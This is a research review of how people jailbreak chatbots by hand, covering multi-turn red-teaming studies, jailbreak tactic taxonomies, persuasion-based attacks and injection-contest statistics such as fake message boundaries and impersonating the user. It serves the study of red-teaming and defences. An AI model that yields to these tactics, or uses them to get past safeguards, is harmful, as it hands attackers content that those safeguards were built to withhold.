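A person attacking a chatbot by hand rarely succeeds with the first message. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-turn attacks, treats such an attack as a series of decisions: what to send, how to use the model's earlier replies, when to retry, when to change direction and when to stop. Skilled attackers tend to make these decisions in a cycle. They probe for the model's limits, use each refusal to guess what triggered it, and change one thing to test the guess. They keep whatever partly worked, and when an attack succeeds, they try it on other requests.

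### The cycle in a password game

In a hypothetical game, a chatbot called the Gatekeeper guards the password "lantern". A player asks for the password and gets the reply "I can't discuss that." The chatbot may have written this because its instructions tell it to keep the secret, or a simple filter may block every message containing the word "password". To find out which, the player asks how long a good password for an email account should be. The question is harmless, so if exactly the same reply comes back, a filter is the likely cause.

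The player next asks what opens the gate, leaving out the blocked word. This time the Gatekeeper answers in character that it has sworn never to tell. The message has passed the filter, and only the chatbot's own instructions still protect the secret. The player then changes the question to ask what the word is for, and the Gatekeeper replies that it gives light. The clue doesn't win the game, but it is worth keeping, and a few more similar questions reveal that the word has seven letters.

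On the next level, a new filter blocks any answer containing the password. The same questions should still work, because none of the earlier answers contained it. If the level instead forbids the chatbot from discussing the password at all, the player will probably need another approach. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes a real game with similar layers. Some levels only instruct the model not to reveal the password, while others also block messages that mention a password or secret and answers that contain the password.

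Partial gains can be valuable in real attacks too. Players of the online game Tensor Trust often wrote their access code into the instructions that protected their account. *Tensor Trust* (2023), the paper on the game, says that this encouraged attackers to extract the instructions first and then enter the code they found there. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) reports that players could also rehearse by trying any text in a sandbox or against their own defence.

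Refusals are usually harder to interpret than the Gatekeeper's, because language models choose their words partly at random. If a rewording gets through 30% of the time, it will fail three times in a row in about a third of cases (0.7³ = 34%). An attacker who drops every idea after one refusal will discard good ones. One success is also weak evidence that the latest change caused it. Repeating each version several times would show whether it works and whether the change helped, but this takes time, and few of the hobbyists interviewed in 2022 and 2023 worked so systematically.

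### Scale AI's experiment of 2024

The 2024 study by Li and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, describes in unusual detail how experienced red-teamers work. The testers all had a university degree, spoke English natively and were American or Canadian. At least six worked on each defence. They used an ordinary chat interface, could not see the model's internals, and could choose between three settings for how random its answers were.

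Testers tried to get harmful answers to 240 requests from HarmBench, a public test set. One tester had up to 30 minutes for each request and rated the result as failed, partly successful or fully successful. A partial success went to a second tester, who started again without seeing the first one's work. A reviewer checked each full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester started from scratch, and another reviewer checked that result.

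A break then counted only if GPT-4o also classified the answer as harmful. This check removed 6% to 12% of the breaks that human reviewers had accepted, so the final rates are probably slightly too low. The rule about starting from scratch may have lowered them further, because it discarded partial progress each time a request changed hands. A team that shared notes might have broken more requests.

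The researchers tested four defences on HarmBench, all built on Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model. RR and Cygnet change the model's internal processing so that it breaks down or stops when the model begins to form harmful content. LAT trains the model to behave safely even when something disturbs its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse partway through a harmful answer as well as at the start. None had a separate safeguard classifier. In the table, a success rate is the share of the 240 requests for which at least one jailbreak attempt succeeded.

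| Defence | Human testers | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Average time per human break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% | 12.6 minutes |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% (not run by Li and colleagues) | 16.5 minutes |

Cygnet's figures for automated attacks are less reliable than the others because they come from its developers' own paper, which may have used a different system prompt. The human testers broke Cygnet more often than RR, even though Cygnet held up better against automated attacks if these figures are roughly right. A defence that stops known automated attacks may only have learned to recognise them. The average times include only successes and can't exceed 30 minutes, so they are a poor guide to how long the harder requests would have taken.

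Li and colleagues also tested RMU, a method meant to remove dangerous knowledge from the model instead of teaching it to refuse. The testers had no technical training in biosecurity and struggled to recover answers to 43 biology questions within half an hour. The researchers dropped the time limit and ended the test after a total of 240 hours of work. The testers then beat the six automated attacks combined by 25.6 percentage points, though they did worse than they had against any of the HarmBench defences.

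### What the testers did

The testers labelled each break with its main tactic, using a list that Scale AI had developed in its commercial work.

| Tactic | General idea |
|---|---|
| Direct request | ask for the harmful content plainly |
| Echoing | get the model to repeat, confirm or expand a harmful statement |
| Hidden intention | spread the request over several turns that each look harmless |
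| Injection | supply a specific input meant to produce a particular output |
| Obfuscation | bury the harmful part among symbols, synonyms or data |
| Output format | ask for an answer in a particular style or format |
| Request framing | place the request in a context that makes an answer seem more acceptable |

Direct requests, obfuscation and hidden intention worked against all the defences. The researchers counted tactics only among successful attacks, so the labels can't show which tactic works best. A tactic could be common in that group because it usually works or because testers tried it constantly. Many attacks also combined several tactics, but each attack had only one label.

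The testers' comments on each defence come closer to showing the cycle. One asked RR plain questions to learn which words made it produce gibberish, then started a new conversation without those words. Several found that RR and LAT never recovered after a refusal, so it made sense only to return to an earlier point in the conversation. With DERTA, they could often persuade the model to comply after a refusal. Testers therefore had to learn from each defence's replies when to start over.

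A technique that worked against one defence could fail against another. One tester relied heavily on a trick that worked on Cygnet, found LAT almost immune to it, and discovered a different one. Another tester asked harmless questions between attempts, hoping to distance the model from its earlier refusals, but didn't know whether this made any difference. That uncertainty fits the "alchemist mindset" from the earlier interviews. Testers also disagreed about the same model. One found that plain requests worked extremely well on Cygnet, while another compared breaking it to squeezing a lot of lemons for a little juice.

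These results no longer show how secure models are, because the testers attacked a small model in mid-2024, without the classifiers that developers have since put around their most capable systems. Half an hour was enough for most requests. By 2026, experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed several hours for some of the best-defended topics, although they were looking for universal jailbreaks, which is harder than getting one answer. Li and colleagues published 537 of the testers' conversations, which are still in use. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites the collection among the main work on multi-turn attacks.

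### Skill or extra turns?

The test setup gave the human testers an advantage, because they could send several messages while every automated attack had to work within a single turn. About 92% of their successful HarmBench attacks took more than one message, and the published conversations average 5.4 messages each. Crescendo, an automated method for longer conversations, already existed, but Li and colleagues left it out because its code wasn't public. They also warn against reading their results as a direct comparison between people and machines.

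The gap of 20 to 65 points on the three open defences could come from skill, from the extra turns or from both. To separate the two, the study would also have needed people limited to one message and automated attackers allowed several, and it had neither. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* therefore claims more than the study supports when it says the collection shows skilled people exploiting conversation in ways that single-turn automation can't reproduce.

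Automated attackers also do better with more turns. In *AutoAdv* (2025), the attacker succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five. The paper attributes the improvement to the attacker's ability to steer the conversation gradually, but five turns also give it five chances to succeed. Five independent tries with a 35% chance each would produce at least one success 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Real tries at the same request are less independent than that, so the conversation may well have helped, but the comparison can't show by how much.

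*MultiBreak* (2026) also finds that multi-turn attacks succeed more often than single prompts written for the same harmful aims, and that success rises with the number of turns. However, it groups its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed. This may favor the conversations, because they had already worked before the comparison and the new single prompts had not.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on the human attacks themselves in *One-Shot is Enough*. They turned Li and colleagues' successful conversations into single prompts and reached success rates of 70.6% to 95.9% on several models, up to 17.5 percentage points above the original conversations. These figures probably overstate the advantage of single prompts, because they take the best of three rewrites for each conversation. Even so, many of these attacks evidently didn't need several turns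 once someone had written them.

The testers may still have needed the turns to find these attacks. A conversation lets an attacker see which part of a request causes trouble and fix it before going on. Someone who later copies the finished attack doesn't have to repeat this search. *MT-JailBench* notes that automated methods may succeed because of better prompts, better decisions about when to change course, or a larger budget. The same three explanations apply to people, and Li and colleagues' design can't separate their effects.

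### What "creative" could mean

In a public challenge by the software company Immersive Labs, people with varying technical skills got a chatbot to reveal a password. The number of winners doesn't measure ingenuity, because a player who copies a known trick also gets the password. Reports on human attackers often attribute their success to creativity. StateScoop's *People deftly extracted 'passwords' from AI chatbots during lab test*, which describes the challenge, concludes that the technology was "no match for human ingenuity".

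Researchers usually call an idea creative if it is both new and appropriate, a definition that *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) also adopts. A jailbreak can count as appropriate if it works. Newness is harder to judge. An attacker might invent a tactic, combine known tactics in a new way, or adapt a known tactic well to a particular model. All three can look equally clever in a transcript, but inventing a tactic may require an unusual idea, while adapting one mostly requires close attention to the model's replies.

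Li and colleagues' testers gave possible examples of each. One used a second language model to prepare false supporting material and named the tactic, which was new to the tester, though others may have used it already. Another combined a favourite style of input with a tactic that Cygnet otherwise tended to resist. The tester who had to replace a trick that failed on LAT was adapting to a new target. Testers mention adjusting to a particular defence much more often than they claim to have invented something, which suggests that most of the daily work is good adaptation.

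An attacker can also succeed without inventing much. Soon after Tensor Trust opened, its designers noticed that leading players were reusing attacks on lower-ranked accounts with weak defences. The game also showed players the full text of every attack on their own account, so they could copy one that had beaten them. Choosing the right old attack for a target takes judgement, but a player's rank on the leaderboard didn't show whether they had invented their attacks or reused them. The templates that individual contestants used across many scenarios in the injection contest are more likely to be original, though nobody established who thought of them first.

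To measure novelty, an organiser would have to compare each attack with all earlier attacks, including those from outside the contest. As in the injection contest, a search for similar wording could miss old ideas that had been reworded, and the organiser couldn't check against attacks that were kept private.

### Editing in the PersonaTeaming study

One small study bears on whether it is better to keep improving an attack or to start another. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that rewrites a harmful test request as an imagined person, or persona, might phrase it. The user describes the persona, reads the rewritten prompts and can edit them. Eleven people who evaluate and red-team AI systems for a living spent about ten minutes writing attacks by hand, ten with a tool that offers fixed categories of attack, and thirty with the persona tool.

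People who made more follow-up edits to the prompts had more successful attacks (r = 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (r = −0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that refining a prompt is more productive than writing another persona.

This fits the cycle of keeping partial gains, but a sample of eleven people is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between editing and success runs from 0.35 to 0.94, so differences in editing could account for anything from 12% to 88% of the variation in success. For personas, the interval runs from −0.91 to −0.14. With eleven people, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.60, positive or negative, to be statistically significant, so any correlation that reaches significance will look large. The researchers also reported only the relationship they considered robust and left out other comparisons, which tends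 to favour exaggerated results.

The two correlations may be largely the same finding. The session had a fixed length, so someone who wrote many personas had less time to edit. Each edited prompt was also another attempt, and more attempts would produce more successes even if nobody learned anything from the replies. Failure could also have led people to write more personas, since someone whose prompts keep failing has good reason to switch to a new one.

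The paper also gives conflicting accounts of one participant. To illustrate the pattern, it describes a participant who wrote the most personas, made only three further edits and had no success. Elsewhere it describes the same participant jailbreaking the model with an edited prompt. The difference may come from which attempts were counted, but in a sample of eleven, one wrong count could noticeably change the result. Deng and colleagues call their numbers hypotheses for later studies to test.

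The participants' remarks are more useful than the correlations for understanding creativity. Several valued the tool's suggestions mainly for helping them when they were stuck, and didn't follow them closely. One applied the basic structure of a suggestion to a different situation, and the attack succeeded. Everyone said the persona tool gave them ideas they would not have thought of, even though they had written the personas. But they always used it last, after practising with the other methods, so the study can't show that the tool made them better attackers.

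### Missing tests of creativity and personality

No published study appears to have tested jailbreakers' creativity or personality and compared their scores with their success. *Hacc-Man* (2024), which presents an arcade game about jailbreaking, says that very little research examines the cognitive side of jailbreaking or involves human participants. Manual exercises are still a small minority of published red-teaming work, according to the 2026 review by Feffer and colleagues.

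Studies of human attackers have mostly recorded the attackers' experience or knowledge. For Anthropic's classifier bounty, Sharma and colleagues asked applicants whether they were newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bounty hunters. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) found signs that participants' prior knowledge affected their success, but no significant difference between those with and without AI assistance (p = 0.12). These studies don't show whether creative people do better than others with the same knowledge and tools.

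Many suitable tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many varied and new ideas for an open problem. In one test, people list unusual uses for a household object, and in another they name ten words that are as unrelated as possible. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) warns that divergent thinking is far from the same thing as creativity. It also notes that people who produce more ideas tend to score as more original. Quantity and quality are therefore as hard to separate in these tests as in a jailbreaking contest.

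General scores may not carry over to a specific task, as *Creativity Benchmark* points out, so jailbreakers would have to take the tests themselves. *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) shows that this is practical, since its participants took a personality questionnaire, a reasoning test and both kinds of creativity test as part of a study of creative work with an AI.

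The closest available measurements of attackers come from conventional hacking. In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) studied 33 cybersecurity professionals who attacked a simulated company network for two days. The participants first completed four scales covering reflective thinking, willingness to take risks and resistance to being swayed by how a choice is worded. Their scores predicted which techniques they used, but their expertise did not. For example, more reflective people spent relatively more effort moving through the network and less on scanning it.

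These results are less certain than they look, because the counts of techniques varied 3.64 times as much as the statistical model assumed. Such extra variation normally makes tests less cautious, since the standard errors come out too small, though Kim and colleagues say it makes theirs more cautious. After a common rough correction, none of the 12 individual effects they report would remain significant, although the overall results for reflective thinking and one of the wording scales would. None of the four scales tests creativity, and the analysis covered the choice of technique, not success. Kim and colleagues mention that Oh and colleagues found a statistical link between these scales and measured hacking skill, but don't give its size or direction.

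*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago, 2026) describes the successful human hacker as calm under pressure, suspicious, confident and drawn to unusual routes. The paper infers this profile from a classification of hackers' motives, a study of dark personality traits and hacking, and a survey of 602 security and software professionals, not from research on jailbreakers. Its own experiments pushed a small language model's internal state towards concepts such as "calm" and measured how well the model solved hacking exercises, so they aren't evidence about human personality.

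It would be fairly easy to test directly whether creativity predicts success in a large contest. If creativity scores correlated with success at r = 0.3, a study would need about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and the injection contest had 464. The organisers would have to give everyone the same tasks and the same number of tries, and score the novelty of attacks separately from the number that succeed. Otherwise, a correlation might only show that creative people enjoy the game more and play longer.

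## Persuasion and social engineering as sources of technique

People who attack models by hand can borrow persuasion tactics from advertising, psychology and fraud. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of influence on a language model: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity (a sense of shared identity). Robert Cialdini, the psychologist who popularized these principles, was a co-author. Fraudsters also use urgency and pretexts, which are invented identities and reasons for asking. Using such methods to trick people into giving away information or access is called social engineering.

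### What changes when the listener is a model

Authority can lead people to do things they know are wrong. Meincke and colleagues cite a 1966 study in which nurses followed improper medical orders more often when a caller claimed to be a physician. Like the nurses, a model can't check who is making a request. It has no job to lose by refusing, but developers train it to give some instructions more weight than others. An attacker can therefore claim to be a professor to make a request look legitimate, or forge text that looks like the developer's instructions.

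Commitment works on people because they like to act consistently with what they have already said or done. A model produces each answer from the text of the conversation, including its own earlier answers, so an earlier agreement matters only while it stays in that text. The agreement can also be invented, and people in the indirect injection contest often inserted made-up exchanges between the user and the assistant.

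Social proof relies on people copying others like themselves. It is unclear who a model's peers would be, so telling a model that many people ask the same question probably works mainly by suggesting that the question is ordinary.

Scarcity makes people want to get something before it runs out, and urgency gives them less time to think. A model has no use for the thing on offer, and a claimed deadline doesn't reduce the computation behind each word of its answer. Urgency may still influence the answer if it makes a delay look harmful.

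Favours and compliments also work differently on a model, which can't use a gift and usually keeps no memory of a compliment once the conversation ends. An attacker can build rapport within one long conversation, but usually not over weeks as a romance scammer would.

Pretexts are much easier to use on a model than on a person. A bank clerk who catches a caller lying will be suspicious of the next call and may warn colleagues. A model usually starts each conversation with no record of the last, so an attacker can try fifty identities in an afternoon, although the provider may notice the pattern.

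### Three explanations

Meincke and colleagues think that models imitate how people respond to persuasion. Models learn from text in which people defer to experts, return favours and follow the crowd, so a similar cue in a prompt makes a compliant answer more likely. If this is the main reason persuasion works on models, even cues that give no information about the purpose of a request, such as flattery, should increase compliance.

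A persuasive prompt may also change the apparent context. A chemistry question that looks dangerous from an anonymous stranger can look routine from a lecturer preparing a class. A false pretext would then mislead a model much as a forged prescription misleads a pharmacist. If this explanation is right, cues about the asker's purpose should work, and cues that reveal nothing about it should have little effect.

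The simplest explanation for why persuasive rewrites work is that any rewording helps, because safety training mainly teaches models to refuse requests that resemble the training examples. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, mention that humans discovered that putting a request in the past tense, which involves no persuasion, works on many models. If rewording alone explains the effect, unpersuasive rewrites should do about as well as persuasive ones.

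### Forty techniques in an automated attack

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) turned research on persuasion into an automated attack. They collected 40 techniques from psychology, marketing and related fields. They classed 31 as ethical, including logical appeals and compliments, and nine as unethical, including threats and false promises. They say the techniques fall into 13 strategies, though their table names 15.

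Models with safety training often refused to write persuasive versions of harmful requests, so the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do it. They found one prompt that got GPT-4 to rewrite a single forbidden question three times with each technique, which gave them 120 training examples. The fine-tuned model could then rewrite other forbidden requests, given only the plain request and the name of a technique.

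In the first experiment, the paraphraser used each technique to write 20 versions of 42 requests, for a total of 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5. A prompt counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave the answer the highest score on a five-point harmfulness scale. GPT-3.5 refused all the plain requests, but persuasive versions worked in all 14 categories of harm. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the best techniques, with success rates above 60% in some categories, while threats generally did worse. The best technique also depended on the topic. Logical appeals worked well for unlicensed legal advice but less well for political campaigning, and appeals to negative emotion showed the opposite pattern.

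For the second experiment, the researchers retrained the paraphraser on 230 successful prompts and tested it on 50 other requests. In each round it tried up to 40 techniques, each in a new conversation, stopping at the first success. The table gives the share of requests with at least one success. PAIR is an automated attack in which a model revises its prompts after reading the target's replies. GCG uses a model's internals to compute a seemingly meaningless string that weakens the model's refusals.

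| Target | Persuasion, 3 rounds | Persuasion, 10 rounds | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 68% | 92% | 30% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 94% | 42% | 86% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 54% | 0% |

The persuasive prompts never worked on Claude 1 or Claude 2 in three rounds, and the other attacks reached at most 4% there.

Ten rounds allow up to 400 attempts per request, so a 92% success rate doesn't mean that a typical persuasive prompt works. On GPT-4, attacks succeeded on 44 of the 50 requests in the first three rounds and on only two more in the next seven. Zeng and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be easier to persuade because they understand persuasion better. But after three rounds, the attacks had succeeded on only one more request with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

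The researchers did not compare persuasive prompts with an equal number of plain rewordings, so the success rates are not enough to distinguish the three explanations. The paraphraser also sometimes changed the request. In one published example, a request about a weapon became a request for a general account of the chemistry that also expressed concern for victims. A model might answer the new version simply because it is a smaller request.

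Tests of defences give some indirect evidence. Rephrasing each prompt before it reached the target lowered the success rate from 92% to 60% on GPT-4 and from 92% to 34% on Llama 2. Splitting words into smaller tokens, which leaves the text unchanged for a human reader, lowered it to 24% on Llama 2 but only to 76% on GPT-4. The exact form of the prompt therefore mattered a great deal for Llama 2, as the rewording explanation predicts. Most successes on GPT-4 survived each change, so the meaning of the prompt probably mattered more for that model.

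### Matched prompts with and without persuasion

Meincke and colleagues made a more direct comparison by pairing each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length, tone and context. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to synthesise lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. They tested seven persuasion principles on each request, with 1,000 conversations for the persuasive version and 1,000 for the control, or 28,000 in total. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Compliance averaged 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones.

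The researchers then tested three more insults and two more drugs in 70,000 conversations. The average increase in compliance from persuasion fell to 28 percentage points. Commitment remained the most reliable principle, but the order of the others varied between analyses. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only about half the cases. In the rest, the model already complied almost always or almost never.

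In a larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models that reason before answering (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). The requests were for help synthesizing six regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, an increase less than half as large as in the original study. Compliance rose for every combination of model and principle, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant.

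| Principle (control → persuasive) | Insult, 2025 | Lidocaine, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | 18.8% → 100% | 0.7% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% | 57% → 76% |
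| Unity | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% | 23% → 45% |

For lidocaine, compliance rates for the control prompts ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%, although none of these prompts was meant to persuade. The choice of supposedly neutral wording could therefore change compliance about as much as the strongest principle did.

The 2026 results also show that a persuasive prompt can be less effective than a plain question. Judging by the published example, the control for commitment was just the plain question, and the models complied with it 47% of the time. They complied less often, 26% to 45% of the time, with the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity. Those four prompts did better than their own controls, but these controls added details, such as a stranger asking the question, that seem to have made refusals more likely.

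Still, rewording alone doesn't easily explain why the persuasive version beat its control for all seven principles. If a change of wording were equally likely to help or hurt, all seven would favor persuasion in only one experiment out of 128. That calculation uses seven pairs of prompts rather than 126,000 independent conversations because the researchers wrote one pair for each principle and repeated it many times. They also warn that the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle, so the table isn't a ranking of the principles.

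Much of the 2026 pattern is consistent with persuasion working by changing the context of a request. The social proof prompt included a statement that students commonly look for different ways to make the substance, which suggests a legitimate purpose, and it raised compliance by 19 points. Praise and a favour indicate little about purpose, and each raised compliance by only seven points. The models' written reasoning sometimes identified the praise as an attempt to flatter them.

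Commitment had the largest effect, at 36 points. The model had first explained how to make an easier, related substance, so its own answer provided a pattern for the next one. The effect may have little to do with a human wish to be consistent.

The unity result fits the imitation explanation better. In the unity test, the model played a chemistry student and complied 45% of the time when the student's sister asked and 23% when a stranger did. A sister doesn't obviously have a better reason to make a controlled drug, but in most stories a student would be more likely to help a sister, and a model trained on such stories could well continue the scene that way.

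If models only imitated people, persuasion should affect them about as much as it affects people. The researchers estimated that the effects in the 2025 study were about ten times as large as is typical in social-science experiments. The smaller effects in 2026 are easier to explain by imitation alone.

These experiments provide little evidence about requests that models nearly always refuse, which are the ones that interest a serious attacker more. The researchers in the 2026 study deliberately chose substances that models only sometimes refused to discuss, which makes an effect easier to detect. The three target models were also the smaller, cheaper ones in their families.

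### Weaker effects in other tests

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller effect of authority. The researchers gave 20 models invented hospital cases and real discharge recommendations, and each model had to choose among two safe and two unsafe actions. Some versions added pressure modelled on Milgram's obedience experiments, such as an order from a superior, a threat, or a claim that colleagues had already complied. They worded each kind of pressure in three ways to reduce the influence of any one phrasing.

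Across about 10 million answers, models without a safety reminder chose an unsafe action in 14.3% of neutral cases and 16.0% of cases with an order from a superior, or about one more unsafe choice in every 59 cases. A one-sentence reminder to verify or escalate anything unsafe lowered the rate by 6.5 percentage points, nearly four times the effect of the order.

The preprint's figures should be read with some caution. Its overall rates, 16.6% without the reminder and 10.1% with it, are both higher than the rate for any single condition, which is impossible if all the rates cover the same answers. The task also measured obedience to unsafe orders, not the release of forbidden information.

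The indirect injection contest offers evidence on how well persuasion worked in attacks written by people. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to identify 27 tactics and label every attempt, averaging about four labels per attempt. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded.

| Tactic | Attempts with this label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reasoning steps | 13,878 | 4.3% |
| Rewards and punishments | 6,575 | 4.0% |
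| Fake message boundaries | 56,603 | 4.0% |
| Claimed legitimate reason | 138,511 | 3.5% |
| Social proof | 15,137 | 3.5% |
| Posing as an authority or the user | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Urgency | 64,244 | 3.3% |
| Emotional manipulation | 1,152 | 1.6% |

Most of these differences are too small to support a practical recommendation. Contestants posed as an authority or as the user in 41% of all attempts, and 3.4% of those attempts succeeded, compared with about 3.0% of the others, as inferred from the totals. Prolific contestants with favourite tactics skew the results, and a tactic could also look weak because people saved it for difficult cases.

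Because the labels overlap, it is hard to credit an attack's success to any one tactic. The published example of rewards and punishments is also presented as a formal protocol that cancels the usual rules. It may have worked because of that format rather than the threatened penalty, especially since threats did poorly in Zeng and colleagues' GPT-3.5 experiment. Tactics that imitate an agent's internal text, such as fake reasoning steps, did at least as well as those borrowed from human persuasion.

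Emotional manipulation had the lowest success rate, at 1.6%, but that is only about 18 successes in 1,152 attempts. The technique also had little chance to work in the contest, because single-turn attacks leave no room to build rapport.

Attacks based mainly on persuasion have had mixed results against other models. Feffer and colleagues mention, without giving figures, that persuasive prompts generated from a few examples were ineffective against the open models they tested. This was one reason they used PAIR for their study of instructions. Their result isn't a failed replication of the 2024 results, because Zeng and colleagues had trained their paraphraser on 230 successes and allowed up to 400 attempts per request.

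Panfilov and colleagues compared four automated attacks, including one based on the 2024 persuasion techniques. With the same number of queries, the persuasion attack did worse overall than PAIR and a related method, which both revise their prompts in response to the target, but it did better against the more robust targets. Persuasion may be more useful as one part of an attack than as a complete method, since a person can combine a pretext with this kind of revision.

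### Social-science scores and human psychologists

In a study mainly about the gap in general ability between attacker and target, Panfilov and colleagues also asked what makes a good attacker. Their attackers were 22 open models that they had trained not to refuse. They compared each model's average attack success with its scores on several tests. Success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and generally less strongly with scores in science and mathematics. The researchers, who count psychology, philosophy and health as social sciences, speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasiveness.

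They also warn that the correlation doesn't establish a cause and that a multiple-choice exam doesn't directly measure persuasion. Stronger models score higher in almost every subject, so a high psychology score partly reflects general ability. With 22 attackers from only five model families, the effect of psychology knowledge is hard to separate from that of other skills, such as following long instructions or writing clearly.

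The attack methods may also have favoured models with strong social skills. All four methods gave the attacker model human-written instructions that encouraged human-like tactics such as role-play and emotional appeals. A human attacker could instead use a code, an unusual format or a trick that exploits the surrounding software.

The correlation therefore doesn't show that psychologists make better jailbreakers. A model that scores higher in psychology is usually better at most other things too, but training in psychology doesn't usually make a person better at chemistry, and it may not make them better at interpreting a model's refusals. To test whether the training helps, researchers would have to compare psychologists with equally experienced jailbreakers who lack it, on the same tasks.

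The test would also have to allow long conversations. If psychological training helps mainly in sessions like Valen Tagliabue's, where the attacker must respond as a conversation develops over hours, tests of single persuasive messages would miss most of the benefit.

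## Jailbreaking craft compared with subject expertise

Psychology is one field that might help a red-teamer, but companies also recruit people who know science, medicine or law. How much that knowledge helps depends on which part of the work they do. To get a dangerous answer out of a guarded model, someone has to get past the safeguard, know what to ask for, and judge whether the answer is correct and dangerous.

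Suppose a chatbot refuses to help people hide money from a divorce court. A practised jailbreaker might get an answer by wrapping the question in a story. A family lawyer would know that moving the money is easy but making a transfer the court can't reverse is hard, and would ask how to do that. The lawyer would also notice if the chatbot recommended a transfer that any judge would quickly reverse, while a layperson could easily record the same answer as a serious failure of the chatbot's safeguards.

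Getting past the safeguard mostly takes craft, meaning practised skill at finding wording or a format that the model will accept. The other two jobs take subject knowledge when the topic is technical. It takes a chemist to see that a synthesis would fail, and a clinician to see that a reassuring answer leaves out the one symptom that matters. With insults, almost anyone can do all three jobs. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports from Microsoft's experience that even a language model can judge well enough whether an answer contains hate speech or explicit sexual content.

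### Novices and experts at jailbreaking

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) compares novices and experts more directly than the other studies covered here. The researchers recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth and asked them to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They counted the 46 people who chose 1 to 5 as novices and the other 46 as experts. "Expert" here therefore means someone who claims to know about jailbreaking, not someone with subject expertise, and few participants rated themselves 8 or higher.

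Every participant tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. They could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and each received a $15 gift card. Human annotators scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response.

Experts more often reached a best score of 2 or 3, while some novices never got past a refusal. Experts also tended to have higher totals across all their attempts. The researchers tested the effect of AI assistance for significance but reported no such test for either of these differences. The totals also depend on how long people kept trying. Because the payment was flat, participants had no financial reason to persist, and novices may have given up sooner.

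The novices and experts clearly worked differently. Thirty-nine novices began by asking for the fake story outright, compared with 11 experts, and every such request failed. Many novices then also demanded that the model ignore its restrictions, which failed too. These failed attempts can't explain the gap in scores, because participants had unlimited attempts and no penalty for refusals.

Most experts imitated published jailbreaks, down to the names of the characters. (The paper reports this as 41 people, or 95.3%, but 41 out of 46 is 89%.) Much of their advantage may have come from reading forum posts, which a novice could do in an evening. Novices wrote more varied prompts, and some came up with a pattern the researchers had not listed, presenting the request as a way to protect someone from harm. Everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer. Including a few people who haven't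 read the forums may help a red-teaming campaign find new kinds of attack.

The study gives evidence about only one of the three jobs, because the researchers supplied the request and anyone who reads newspapers can tell whether a fake news story is believable. A journalist would have had little advantage over a plumber. The results might be quite different if the task were to get a working method for contaminating a water supply, because most people wouldn't know which details to press for.

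Scale AI's testers had no biosecurity training, and the biology part of their 2024 experiment went more slowly than the rest. But that part also involved a different defence, so their lack of training may not have been what slowed them down.

### Recruiting for craft

When Anthropic tested its early classifiers, it recruited people mainly for their jailbreaking skill. Most of the 405 people it invited said they had jailbroken models before, and a noticeable share were full-time bounty hunters. Sharma and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score the application answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and admitted the highest scorers.

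This is evidence of what Anthropic thought it needed. It doesn't show that experienced people did better, because the company chose them partly for their experience. A model also assigned the scores based on application forms, and this method may favour people who write well about jailbreaking over people who are good at it.

Anthropic could recruit this way because it supplied the questions and graded the answers itself. A participant who knew no chemistry could therefore earn a reward. The non-expert attackers the test was meant to represent would not have had this help.

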